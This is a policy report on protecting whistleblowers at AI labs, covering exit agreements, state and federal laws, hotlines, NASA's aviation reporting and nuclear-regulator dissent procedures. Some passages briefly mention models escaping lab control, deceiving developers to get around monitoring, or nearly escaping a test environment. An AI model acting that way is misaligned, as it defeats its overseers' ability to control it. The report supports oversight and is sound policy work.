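AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that in 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the victim had first reported internally. This figure covers only people who suffered retaliation, so it does not show how often internal reporting leads to punishment. A retaliation rate would measure what share of all the people who reported were punished.

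Suppose that 750 of 1,000 whistleblowers tell their employer first and 250 go straight to the SEC. If 40 people suffer retaliation and 38 of them had reported internally, internal reporters make up 95 per cent of those punished, but only about 5 per cent of internal reporters were punished. If 400 people suffer retaliation and 380 of them had reported internally, the first figure is still 95 per cent, but about half of internal reporters were punished.

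In both versions, people who reported internally first are about six times as likely to be punished as those who went straight to the SEC. If whistleblowers in general report internally first about as often as the SEC's award recipients, roughly three-quarters of whom did, the figure may indicate extra danger. This is probably partly because an employer can't easily punish someone it doesn't know has complained, which is a reason to offer anonymity inside the company too.

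### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement clauses that barred them from ever criticizing the company. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the clauses covered even criticism based on public facts. Employees who signed were also not allowed to say that the agreement existed.

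OpenAI tied its non-disparagement clause to pay that employees had already earned. Under its termination papers, departing employees had 60 days to sign a release containing the clause if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He was risking nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

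Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, since he may not have read every clause. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released them from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

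Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the clause still had an effect, because former employees could not know whether the company would use it. A lab that does not intend to enforce such a clause should therefore remove it and tell everyone who signed.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. SEC rules forbid companies to impede people from contacting the commission about possible securities law violations. Transformer reported that OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators, and that it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, wrote to Altman about the agreements that year, according to his office's *Support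 Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles.

They wanted companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks in their agreements and to stop using vested pay to punish it. This demand has had the most success. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it used non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides made the promise. It said its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, but not internal reports or reports to regulators. Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had stopped including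 them and would not enforce existing ones against people with safety concerns. OpenAI's exception for mutual promises is reasonable when two sides are settling a dispute, though a lab could abuse it by offering a mutual agreement to every critic it worries about.

The signatories also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. California now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal process and to share the results with their directors. It doesn't require a channel to an independent organization, which might have been the most useful part for settling a technical disagreement.

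Another demand was for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Outsiders can't easily check a company's culture, but OpenAI's survey answer suggests that some of its staff still have to be careful about what they say in public.

Finally, the letter asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate internal process if one exists. This demand has made the least progress. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI ticked a box for "full" protection of outside disclosures but mentioned only government agencies in its added note.

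### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta enforced a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, over her critical memoir, *Careless People*, published in March 2025. Meta called the book false and took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court, under her severance agreement, which contained the clause. An emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book, without deciding whether her claims were true, but the publisher kept selling it.

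According to a Future of Life Institute summary, Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke the order. Transformer describes a London event in late 2025 where Wynn-Williams mimed sealed lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook and let the writer Cory Doctorow answer.

Meta argues that she signed voluntarily. People do accept money in return for silence, and a company would have less reason to pay if it could never rely on the promise. But the public also had an interest in hearing her and was not a party to the deal. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labor law, has found some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses unlawfully broad. This does little for senior staff, because the law the board enforces generally doesn't protect managers.

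### The case for confidentiality

Employers have a much better case for keeping information secret than for banning criticism. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad whistleblower law might let a disgruntled employee give a lab's valuable methods to competitors without being punished. Bommasani and colleagues add that someone could misuse disclosed information to compromise safety and security. For example, a detailed account of how to get around a model's safeguards could do more harm than the problem it was meant to expose.

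Confidentiality can help internal critics too. Researchers who expect their half-formed doubts to reach the press will write down fewer of them, and managers who fear leaks will invite fewer people to meetings about risks.

These arguments don't justify forbidding a former employee to call a lab reckless on the basis of public facts. They are also weak grounds for forbidding confidential reports to a government office. Since 2016, US law has let people give trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. That exception doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

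### A researcher who objects to something lawful

A hypothetical researcher in San Francisco works for a lab that plans to let an unreleased model write and run code throughout the lab's systems. The researcher thinks the monitoring is too weak, and sees a 5 per cent chance that the model will escape the lab's control and do serious harm. As far as anyone knows, the plan is legal. The researcher raises the concern with a manager, without success, then writes to California's attorney general and loses their job.

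California's general whistleblower law would probably not help, because it protects employees who report something only if they have reasonable cause to believe it violates the law. Until recently, even a lab that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not have broken any law, as Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes some of their promises legally binding. Any employee in California can report a breach. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

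The protection for reporting dangers applies only to a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A member of the safety team would probably qualify. A product engineer who found the same problem might not, and a contractor would not. Early drafts also covered contractors and board members, but a late amendment removed them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

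The danger must also be a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and neither would a huge cyberattack directed by a person.

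Our researcher is worried about loss of control, which is on the list. It is unclear whether a 5 per cent chance makes a risk "material", because the law sets no minimum probability. The researcher would also need some evidence that the harm could reach 50 people or $1 billion, which is hard to find for something that has never happened.

A good lawyer would probably look for a violation instead. SB 53 requires large developers to cover the internal use of models in their frameworks, so the weak monitoring might contradict something the lab has published. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, including when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the researcher had seen that happen and reasonably believed the lab had not reported it,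 they could report the lab's failure even if they were not a covered employee.

If the researcher had used the anonymous reporting process that SB 53 requires large developers to provide, the lab would have had to send them monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it would also have had to share such reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. Covered employees can use the process if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI warns that someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under that section.

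In court, the researcher would have to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The lab would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. According to the law's text on FindLaw, a judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider how the lab's conduct might frighten other employees. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* explains that SB 53 also bars contracts that prevent these disclosures, so a lab can't avoid the law with a broad non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement.

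The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.002 per cent of a year's sales, so a damages claim is the more serious threat.

Winning the case would protect the researcher from punishment, but the deployment might still go ahead. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law.

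### Other places, other answers

The researcher would have a stronger claim in the lab's New York office. The state's Labor Law protects employees and many contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths. The state's new frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section, so lab staff there depend on the Labor Law. Illinois's general whistleblower law has protected similar reports since January 2025, and it also protects employees who report breaches of the frontier AI law that the state passed in 2026.

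Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who speak up if they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that speaking up is in the public interest, even if no law has been broken.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers more people than most American laws, including contractors, job applicants and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. It also puts the burden on employers to justify harmful treatment of a whistleblower. But it covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, or acts that defeat the purpose of those rules. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act itself. This may not help someone reporting an internal deployment, because a recital to the act says some purely internal uses of a company's own model fall outside its obligations for general-purpose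 models.

The directive does come close to the last demand of the Right to Warn letter. It lets people go public if the authorities fail to take appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to think the public faces an imminent or obvious danger.

| Law | Protects warnings about lawful dangers? | Covers contractors? | Protects going to the press? |
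|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only catastrophic dangers, and only for some employees | No | No |
| New York's Labor Law | Yes | Many | No |
| Illinois's Whistleblower Act | Yes | Some | No |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Some | In narrow circumstances |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Mostly not | Yes | In some circumstances |
| Proposed federal AI bill | Yes, if the lab fails to respond appropriately | Yes | No |

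### The federal bill

Grassley and five other senators, split evenly between Republicans and Democrats with Grassley included, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has its own whistleblower section and would also restrict state regulation of AI for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. All three were still proposals in August 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

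Grassley's bill would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, either inside the company or to the government. US law has for decades protected federal employees who report such dangers. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job in 2004 after telling the Washington Post that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk. An appeals board ordered her reinstatement in 2011. The precedent is encouraging for our researcher, but an AI lab might train several generations of models in the time her case took.

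Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to its phrase "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Under that wording, a whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the lab's response was inadequate, and the lab could cite almost any response in its defense. They also want the bill to cover outside evaluators, who often test a model without working for the lab, and to protect whistleblowers' immigration status.

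Another gap is compensation for lost equity. The bill would give a successful whistleblower their job back and twice their lost pay, but the courts have not settled whether employees can also recover unvested shares. If the engineer in the earlier example missed a year's salary of $400,000, they could claim $800,000 but might not recover their $2 million in unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover equity explicitly.

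The SEC pays whistleblowers for useful information. Bullock and Arnold report that by mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, an average of about $5 million. A scheme like this wouldn't easily transfer to safety disagreements, because the SEC pays awards out of the penalties it collects, and a lab that has done nothing illegal pays no penalty.

### What the law cannot reach

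Anti-retaliation law works best against decisions that leave a record, such as dismissals and demotions. Even then, the reason for the decision can be hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues mention that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, a claim that outsiders have little way to check.

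Subtler punishments, such as leaving a critic out of discussions, are even harder to prove. Some exclusion may not be retaliation, since a researcher who opposes a project is a poor choice to lead it. Even under OpenAI's ban on deliberate isolation, the critic would have to show a pattern, and probably intent, in dozens of small choices by different people.

The law also does little to protect critics from future employers. A lab that decides not to interview someone known as a troublemaker doesn't have to say why, so the applicant may never find out. Because there are only a few leading labs, a bad reputation at two or three of them could rule out much of a researcher's career.

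A lab can look for some of this itself. A year or two after someone raises a serious concern, the lab could compare their reviews, bonuses and project assignments with those of similar colleagues. One case would rarely prove anything, but if critics' careers repeatedly stalled under the same director, the board would have good reason to investigate.

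## Hotlines, confidential reporting and speak-up guardians

A director can hold back a critic's career only if they know who the critic is. Many organizations therefore have channels where staff can report a concern anonymously or give their name only to someone who promises not to pass it on. These channels also bypass managers who might stop a warning. Three kinds have a long enough record to judge: company hotlines, a US system for reporting aviation hazards, and the guardians who hear staff concerns in English hospitals.

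### Company hotlines

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US public companies to let staff report accounting concerns anonymously, and many companies take reports on other subjects through the same hotline. An outside contractor usually runs the phone line and website. Each report goes to the department that handles its subject, such as legal, internal audit or human resources. Someone who reports anonymously online can return to the website to read the company's reply.

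Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 public companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest hotline provider. About 55 per cent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8 per cent concerned workplace safety. Less than 1 per cent concerned accounting, the subject Congress had in mind. A lab that opens a hotline should probably expect far more reports about personnel matters than about its models.

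Stubben and Welch also found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer fines and lawsuits afterwards. In a 2018 draft of the study, companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20 per cent less in settlements over three years. This fits the explanation that the number of reports mainly reflects how willing people are to mention problems, which lets managers fix more of them early. If it mainly reflected how many problems a company has, companies with more reports should have faced more fines and lawsuits.

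In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a summary of that draft, Stubben and Welch (2018) concluded that a high number of reports indicates "an effort by management to get ahead of problems". Edmondson's research on hospital drug errors had a similar result, but with a far smaller sample.

The correlation doesn't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Honest, competent managers may attract more reports and also break fewer laws, and their companies might have faced just as few lawsuits without a hotline. Stubben and Welch adjusted for other differences between companies, but good management is hard to measure. The anti-corruption center U4 cites the finding as a benefit of internal reporting systems, though the data don't establish that the systems caused it. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of danger at a lab, because a risky model that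 breaks no rule may lead to neither until it causes harm.

A hotline also has to work when someone uses it. For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) sent each of nearly 250 large US companies four invented inquiries about bribery, financial manipulation, harassment and discrimination. One company in five had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. About 10 per cent did not respond promptly.

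Some of the supposedly anonymous hotlines could identify the people who used them. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes 2018), an earlier version of the study, describes a company where the employee who answered told the anonymous caller it was the wrong number, then realized her mistake and used caller ID to call back. Another company's hotline accepted emails only from identifiable company accounts. The codes of conduct at 13 per cent of the companies discouraged anonymous reporting.

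Still, most companies replied within two weeks, and Soltes concluded that critics exaggerate how often companies ignore their hotlines. The replies gave less reason to trust the companies' judgement. One inquiry asked whether the company should let a city council member, who might later vote on its zoning, use its parking lot for his child's school. Most companies wanted more information, but 46 answered straight away, splitting almost evenly between yes and no. Differences in company policy may explain some of the split, but the question was fairly simple. Judging whether a model is safe to release is much harder, and hotline staff usually know about law or personnel, not machine learning.

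Soltes's test also couldn't show whether companies investigate reports well. He cites a manager at the security company ADT who found that more than seven hotline calls over two years had pointed to the same theft. Nobody had investigated them properly. The scheme cost ADT over $100,000, and the manager thought acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

People who report through a hotline often never learn what the company did, because the company worries about lawsuits and the privacy of the accused. This secrecy makes sense for a misconduct report, which may end in someone's dismissal. A safety disagreement usually has no accused person, so a lab can usually explain why it is going ahead with a launch without invading anyone's privacy.

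A hotline can even do harm if the people it exposes go unpunished. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on what happens when companies punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which its authors say is usual. Such experiments simplify greatly, but the warning in the title fits the research on futility.

### Reporting hazards to NASA

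In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood a controller's clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United told its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how this led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

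The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licenses. It pays for much of the Aviation Safety Reporting System but has NASA run it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that having NASA receive the reports would protect people's identities and so bring in more information. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars the system's analysts and managers from also working for the FAA or an airline.

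Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report a mistake or hazard to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved, sends back the strip of the form bearing the reporter's name without keeping a copy, and destroys the original report. The reporter can use the strip to prove that they filed a report, but NASA can no longer tell anyone who wrote it.

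The FAA won't ask NASA for reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish anyone, except when they concern a crime or an accident. NASA forwards reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them. Other reporters have more than a promise to rely on, because the FAA would have to break the regulation to use their reports against them, and it usually doesn't have their names. According to the FAA, as of 2021 nobody had breached the system's confidentiality while NASA was running it.

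Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their license if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
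- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

These conditions prevent a pilot from breaking a rule on purpose and escaping the penalty by filing a report, but a pilot who has made an honest mistake still has a selfish reason to report it. The FAA still seems to think that protection encourages people to share information. In October 2026, it issued an order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

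The system received about 400 reports a month at first and nearly 9,000 a month in 2023. Some of this growth came from online forms and from reports that airlines' own programs pass on, but pilots clearly trust the system enough to use it.

NASA cannot make anyone fix a hazard, but it sends alerts to airports, manufacturers, the FAA and others who can act. Los Angeles airport, for example, replied to one alert by promising to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather. NASA sent 2,100 alerts between 2007 and 2016 and received 887 responses, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a presentation by the system's director (Connell, 2017). In a third of the responses, the recipient had acted or begun to act because of the alert, and in another fifth, the recipient disputed the facts. Recipients therefore reported acting or starting to act on about one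 alert in seven, though others may have acted without replying.

### Near misses at Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Pilots had been reporting close calls with helicopters there for decades. Insurance Journal's *Near-Misses at Washington Airport Worried Pilots Long Before Fatal Crash* (2025) reports that Reuters found 46 helicopter incidents at the airport in NASA's database, 26 of them near misses or recklessly close encounters. In May 2024 a helicopter passed 300 feet below an airliner, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Pilots have reported repeated close calls similar to fatal collision*.

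One pilot complained in 1989 of a seventh near miss in four and a half years. The pilot pointed out that helicopters and airliners used different radio frequencies, so their crews could not hear each other. More than 36 years later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that separate frequencies had added to the risk on the night of the collision.

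Hindsight makes these reports stand out from the two million others NASA had received, but the FAA had more evidence than any single report. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyze them sufficiently or act in time. The FAA also failed to act on recommendations from its own local controllers. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), by the NTSB's chair, lists deficiencies in the FAA's safety culture among the issues the investigation examined.

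NASA's system worked as intended. Pilots felt safe enough to report, and anyone could read many of the reports in a public database. The failure came later, at an agency that could change the helicopter routes, so better protection for pilots would not have helped. Jones and Kelly would call that agency a deaf organization.

### Why the NASA model doesn't suit disputes with a boss

According to Connell's presentation, the system is not for whistleblowing, enforcement or adversarial cases. It works best when readers can learn from an event without knowing who was involved. A report about a confusing runway marking, for example, is still useful with the names removed. But if a researcher complains that a particular director overruled the safety team, removing the names means nobody can tell whom to question or what to fix.

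The immunity wouldn't help the researcher much either. It protects people from a regulator when they have broken a rule by mistake, but a researcher who objects to a launch has usually broken no rule and is afraid of their employer. The system also has no procedure for deciding who is right in a disagreement.

AI labs could still use something similar for hazards they share. If a model at one lab nearly escaped its test environment through a gap in the monitoring, an independent body could warn the other labs, which nobody did for TWA. Staff might report their own mistakes more readily if they knew the body would not tell their managers. But with only a few leading labs, readers could often guess which one a report came from, and labs might worry that it would reveal trade secrets. An AI version would need to limit who could read the details.

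### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

Since October 2016, every National Health Service (NHS) trust in England, the type of organization that runs most hospitals, has had to have a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian to support staff who raise concerns. The barrister Robert Francis, who had led an inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, recommended the role in *Freedom to Speak Up*, his 2015 review of how the NHS treated such staff.

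Guardians work for the trust but outside the normal chain of managers. They usually know who raised a concern, but they pass the concern on without the person's name unless the person agrees to share it. Guardians don't normally investigate. They find someone who can, check on progress, and tell the person who spoke up what happened. They can go directly to the chief executive, and they report regularly to the board.

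Guardians recorded about 7,000 cases in 2017–18 and more than 32,000 in 2023–24, according to the National Guardian's Office, which trained and advised them. Just under a fifth of the cases in 2023–24 involved patient safety. Many more were about colleagues' behavior, as is also true of reports to company hotlines. The share of anonymous cases fell from about 18 per cent in the first year to less than 10 per cent, which suggests that most people will give their name to someone they can meet and question. The fall may also mean that the most frightened staff did not go to a guardian at all.

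The growing number of cases doesn't seem to have made staff as a whole more confident. In the service's annual survey, a little over 60 per cent say they feel safe speaking up about anything that concerns them, and only about half are confident that their organization would address the concern. Neither figure changed much between 2021 and 2024. Most staff never contact a guardian, so the survey could miss benefits for those who do. The gap between the two answers suggests that doubt about whether the organization will act is at least as big a problem as fear of speaking up.

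The most thorough independent evaluation came from Aled Jones and colleagues in 2022, funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research. They interviewed 87 guardians and studied six trusts in detail. Trusts had set up the role in very different ways. Some guardians had dedicated time, while others had to fit the role around another job, and lack of time was a common complaint. They concluded that guardians needed a clear strategy, enough time and regular checks on how the role was working. The study is good evidence about what makes the job difficult, but it could not show whether guardians made patients safer.

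Guardians also depend on the NHS trust that pays them. If executives reject a concern, the guardian can take it to the board, but the board may side with the executives, as it did at the Countess of Chester Hospital.

The National Guardian's Office offered some outside support, although it could not force a trust to act. In July 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the office, after a review by Penny Dash found too many bodies with overlapping responsibility for patient safety. Trusts were to keep their guardians, but unless another body provides that support, guardians will have fewer sources of help when their own trust is the problem. The office's figures also let outsiders compare trusts, and a lab with a single guardian would have no such comparison.

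### What anonymity costs

Anonymity should make people less afraid to report, and field research that Soltes cites supports this. But *Influences on students decisions to report cheating*, a laboratory experiment, found no significant difference between anonymous and named reporting. Rewarding students for their group's test scores instead of their own did increase reporting. The students had no careers at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a researcher with millions of dollars in unvested shares would behave.

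An investigator often needs to ask an anonymous reporter questions. Most of the companies in Soltes's test wanted more information before answering the parking-lot question. In 13 per cent of the replies to NASA's alerts, the recipient said there was too little information to act on. A website that gives the reporter a private case number lets the investigator ask questions without learning the reporter's name, but this works only if the reporter logs in again. Such an exchange would be a slow way to argue about a model evaluation, where each answer may raise another question.

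In a small expert team, the content of a report can also reveal who wrote it. Suppose 60 people work on a model, and one of them reports anonymously that a test of the model's monitoring was inadequate. The report mentions logs that only 12 of them can open and an argument at a meeting that 4 of the 12 attended. The manager has four suspects, and one of them may have complained about the monitoring before. Leaving out the logs and the meeting would protect the author but remove most of the evidence. Connell estimated that more than 1.1 million people could report to NASA, so a pilot can give far more detail and still be hard to identify.

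A manager who guesses wrong about who made a report may punish someone who never complained. The person who did make it may also find it harder to win a retaliation case, since the lab can say it didn't know who had reported.

Confidential reporting avoids some of these problems. Someone trustworthy knows the author's name, can ask questions and can judge whether the author knows enough to be right, while the managers see only the concern. The recipient must be able to refuse to reveal the name. When the steel company's board asked who had criticized the company's divisions, the researcher could refuse to answer because the board was not the researcher's employer. A human resources employee might have found it harder to refuse.

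A lab should probably offer both anonymous and confidential reporting. Anonymity suits misconduct reports backed by documents that an investigator can check without the reporter's help. A safety disagreement usually needs a conversation, so confidential reporting is better, and many critics will eventually have to argue their case under their own name.

### Which features the evidence supports

No one seems to have randomly assigned organizations to different kinds of reporting channel. The evidence for the features below comes from systems that differ in many other ways, so none of these features has strong support.

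| Feature | Main reason to include it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A recipient independent of the people who could punish the reporter | Pilots have sent NASA reports for 50 years, and the regulator cannot use most of them against the reporter | Moderate |
| Two-way contact | Investigators often need more information before they can act | Moderate |
| Feedback to the person who reported | People who expect nothing to happen tend to keep quiet | Moderate, but mostly indirect |
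| Deadlines for a reply | A late answer is useless if the launch has already happened | Weak |
| Published outcomes | Staff can see whether reporting works, and others can learn from the problem | Weak |

The weak grades reflect thin evidence and are not a reason for a lab to leave these features out. Deadlines are easy to set and check. The EU's whistleblower directive gives organizations seven days to acknowledge a report and usually three months to provide feedback. Three months may be reasonable for a fraud investigation, but a lab could release a model and start training the next one in that time, so an urgent safety concern needs an answer before the lab makes the decision in question.

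Publishing reports isn't enough. NASA had put many of the warnings about Reagan airport online, but the system lacked someone with the power to fix the problem and a duty to answer. If a lab publishes the number of concerns it receives, it should also publish how many led to a change, how many it rejected and why, leaving out details that would identify the reporters. Otherwise, staff and outsiders can't tell whether the lab does anything with the concerns it collects.

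Soltes's test supports a much simpler precaution. A lab can ask an outsider to submit a few test concerns each year, using only the contact details it gives its staff, and see whether anyone competent replies.

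## Formal procedures for disputing a technical judgement

A hotline investigator can check whether staff skipped a required test, but usually can't tell whether the lab required the right one. An engineer who disputes the choice of test needs a reviewer who understands the tests well enough to judge the argument.

Some US government agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), NASA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), have their own versions of a procedure for disputing technical judgements. The objector puts the argument in writing, experts outside the objector's management chain may review it, and whoever is responsible for the decision replies in writing. An objector who is still dissatisfied can appeal, and the agency keeps a record of the argument.

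### Two ways to object at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects US nuclear plants. Before the agency issues a document such as an inspection report, the staff who worked on it normally sign to show that they agree. Any of them who disagrees can file a "non-concurrence" instead. The agency must then reply formally in writing, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*. An inspector who had no part in the document can't use this process.

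Once the agency has settled its position, an employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), even if they already raised the same concern in a non-concurrence that failed. Under the NRC's directive (2023), almost any employee or contractor can file, though contractors can't appeal. People who want confidentiality can ask a manager to file for them, but the program does not take anonymous objections.

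Objectors have to describe the position they dispute, explain what could happen if the agency keeps it, and propose alternatives. They also rate the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low. They can do all this during working hours. The agency then aims to keep to this timetable:

| Stage | Who is responsible | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the objection qualifies | The program's manager and the director of enforcement | 10 |
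| Try to settle it informally | The program's manager, with the objector and the decision-maker | 10 |
| Choose a panel | The same people and the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Review the objection and write a report | The panel | 75 |
| Decide and give reasons | Usually the head of the office that took the disputed position | 30 |

The panel normally has three members, one from a list the objector can supply. No member should have authority over the objector, and as far as possible none should have helped to form the disputed position. The panel first agrees a short summary of the issues with the objector, which makes it harder to answer a question the objector didn't ask. Members should ignore the objector's qualifications and possible motives. Vandekerckhove and Langenberg similarly objected to managers who question the speaker instead of listening.

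The panel only advises, so the decision-maker can reject its conclusions, but has to explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. The employee can then appeal to the agency's top staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. The employee must carry out the final decision even if they still disagree.

The agency posts closed cases on an internal website. It asks objectors whether they want the file made public, but managers decide what to release.

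These rules protect the objector's argument fairly well until the decision. Then the head of the office whose position is in dispute, who also helped choose the panel, decides whether the office was wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists complains in *NRC's Decision Making* that the objector's nominee will always be in a minority on the panel. But a panel on which the objector had a majority would be no more impartial. It might be better for each side to name one member and for someone with no stake in the decision to choose the chair.

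The process is also slow. It can take the full 135 business days, or 27 weeks, and an appeal can bring the total to about ten and a half months. The NRC expects managers to act sooner on an immediate danger, but filing an objection does not automatically suspend the decision. A late answer can still be useful for nuclear plants because they run for decades, but it seldom would be at an AI lab.

### How safe the NRC's staff feel

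In a 1994 survey of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff, 25 per cent thought the climate for filing a differing professional opinion (DPO) was favorable and 40 per cent thought it was not. Some called filing one "suicidal to your career". These figures come from the agency's study of reprisal and "chilling effect", its term for a perception that managers suppress, discourage or punish dissent. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes a partly redacted copy of the study.

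The NRC's inspector general has surveyed all staff every few years since 1998. The share of respondents who said it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015. The share who thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal rose from 37 per cent in 2002 to 64 per cent in 2015. But neither figure had changed significantly since 2009, and the response rate had fallen from 87 to 70 per cent over the same period. The 64 per cent therefore represent only about 45 per cent of all staff, and the views of those who didn't respond are unknown.

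In 2015 about 62 per cent said they would be willing to use the two procedures. About 15 per cent said they would not, and 82 per cent of those gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. Roughly a third of staff thought that using the procedures harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know. Lochbaum (2018) estimated in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that fewer than a dozen of the agency's roughly 3,000 employees filed a DPO each year.

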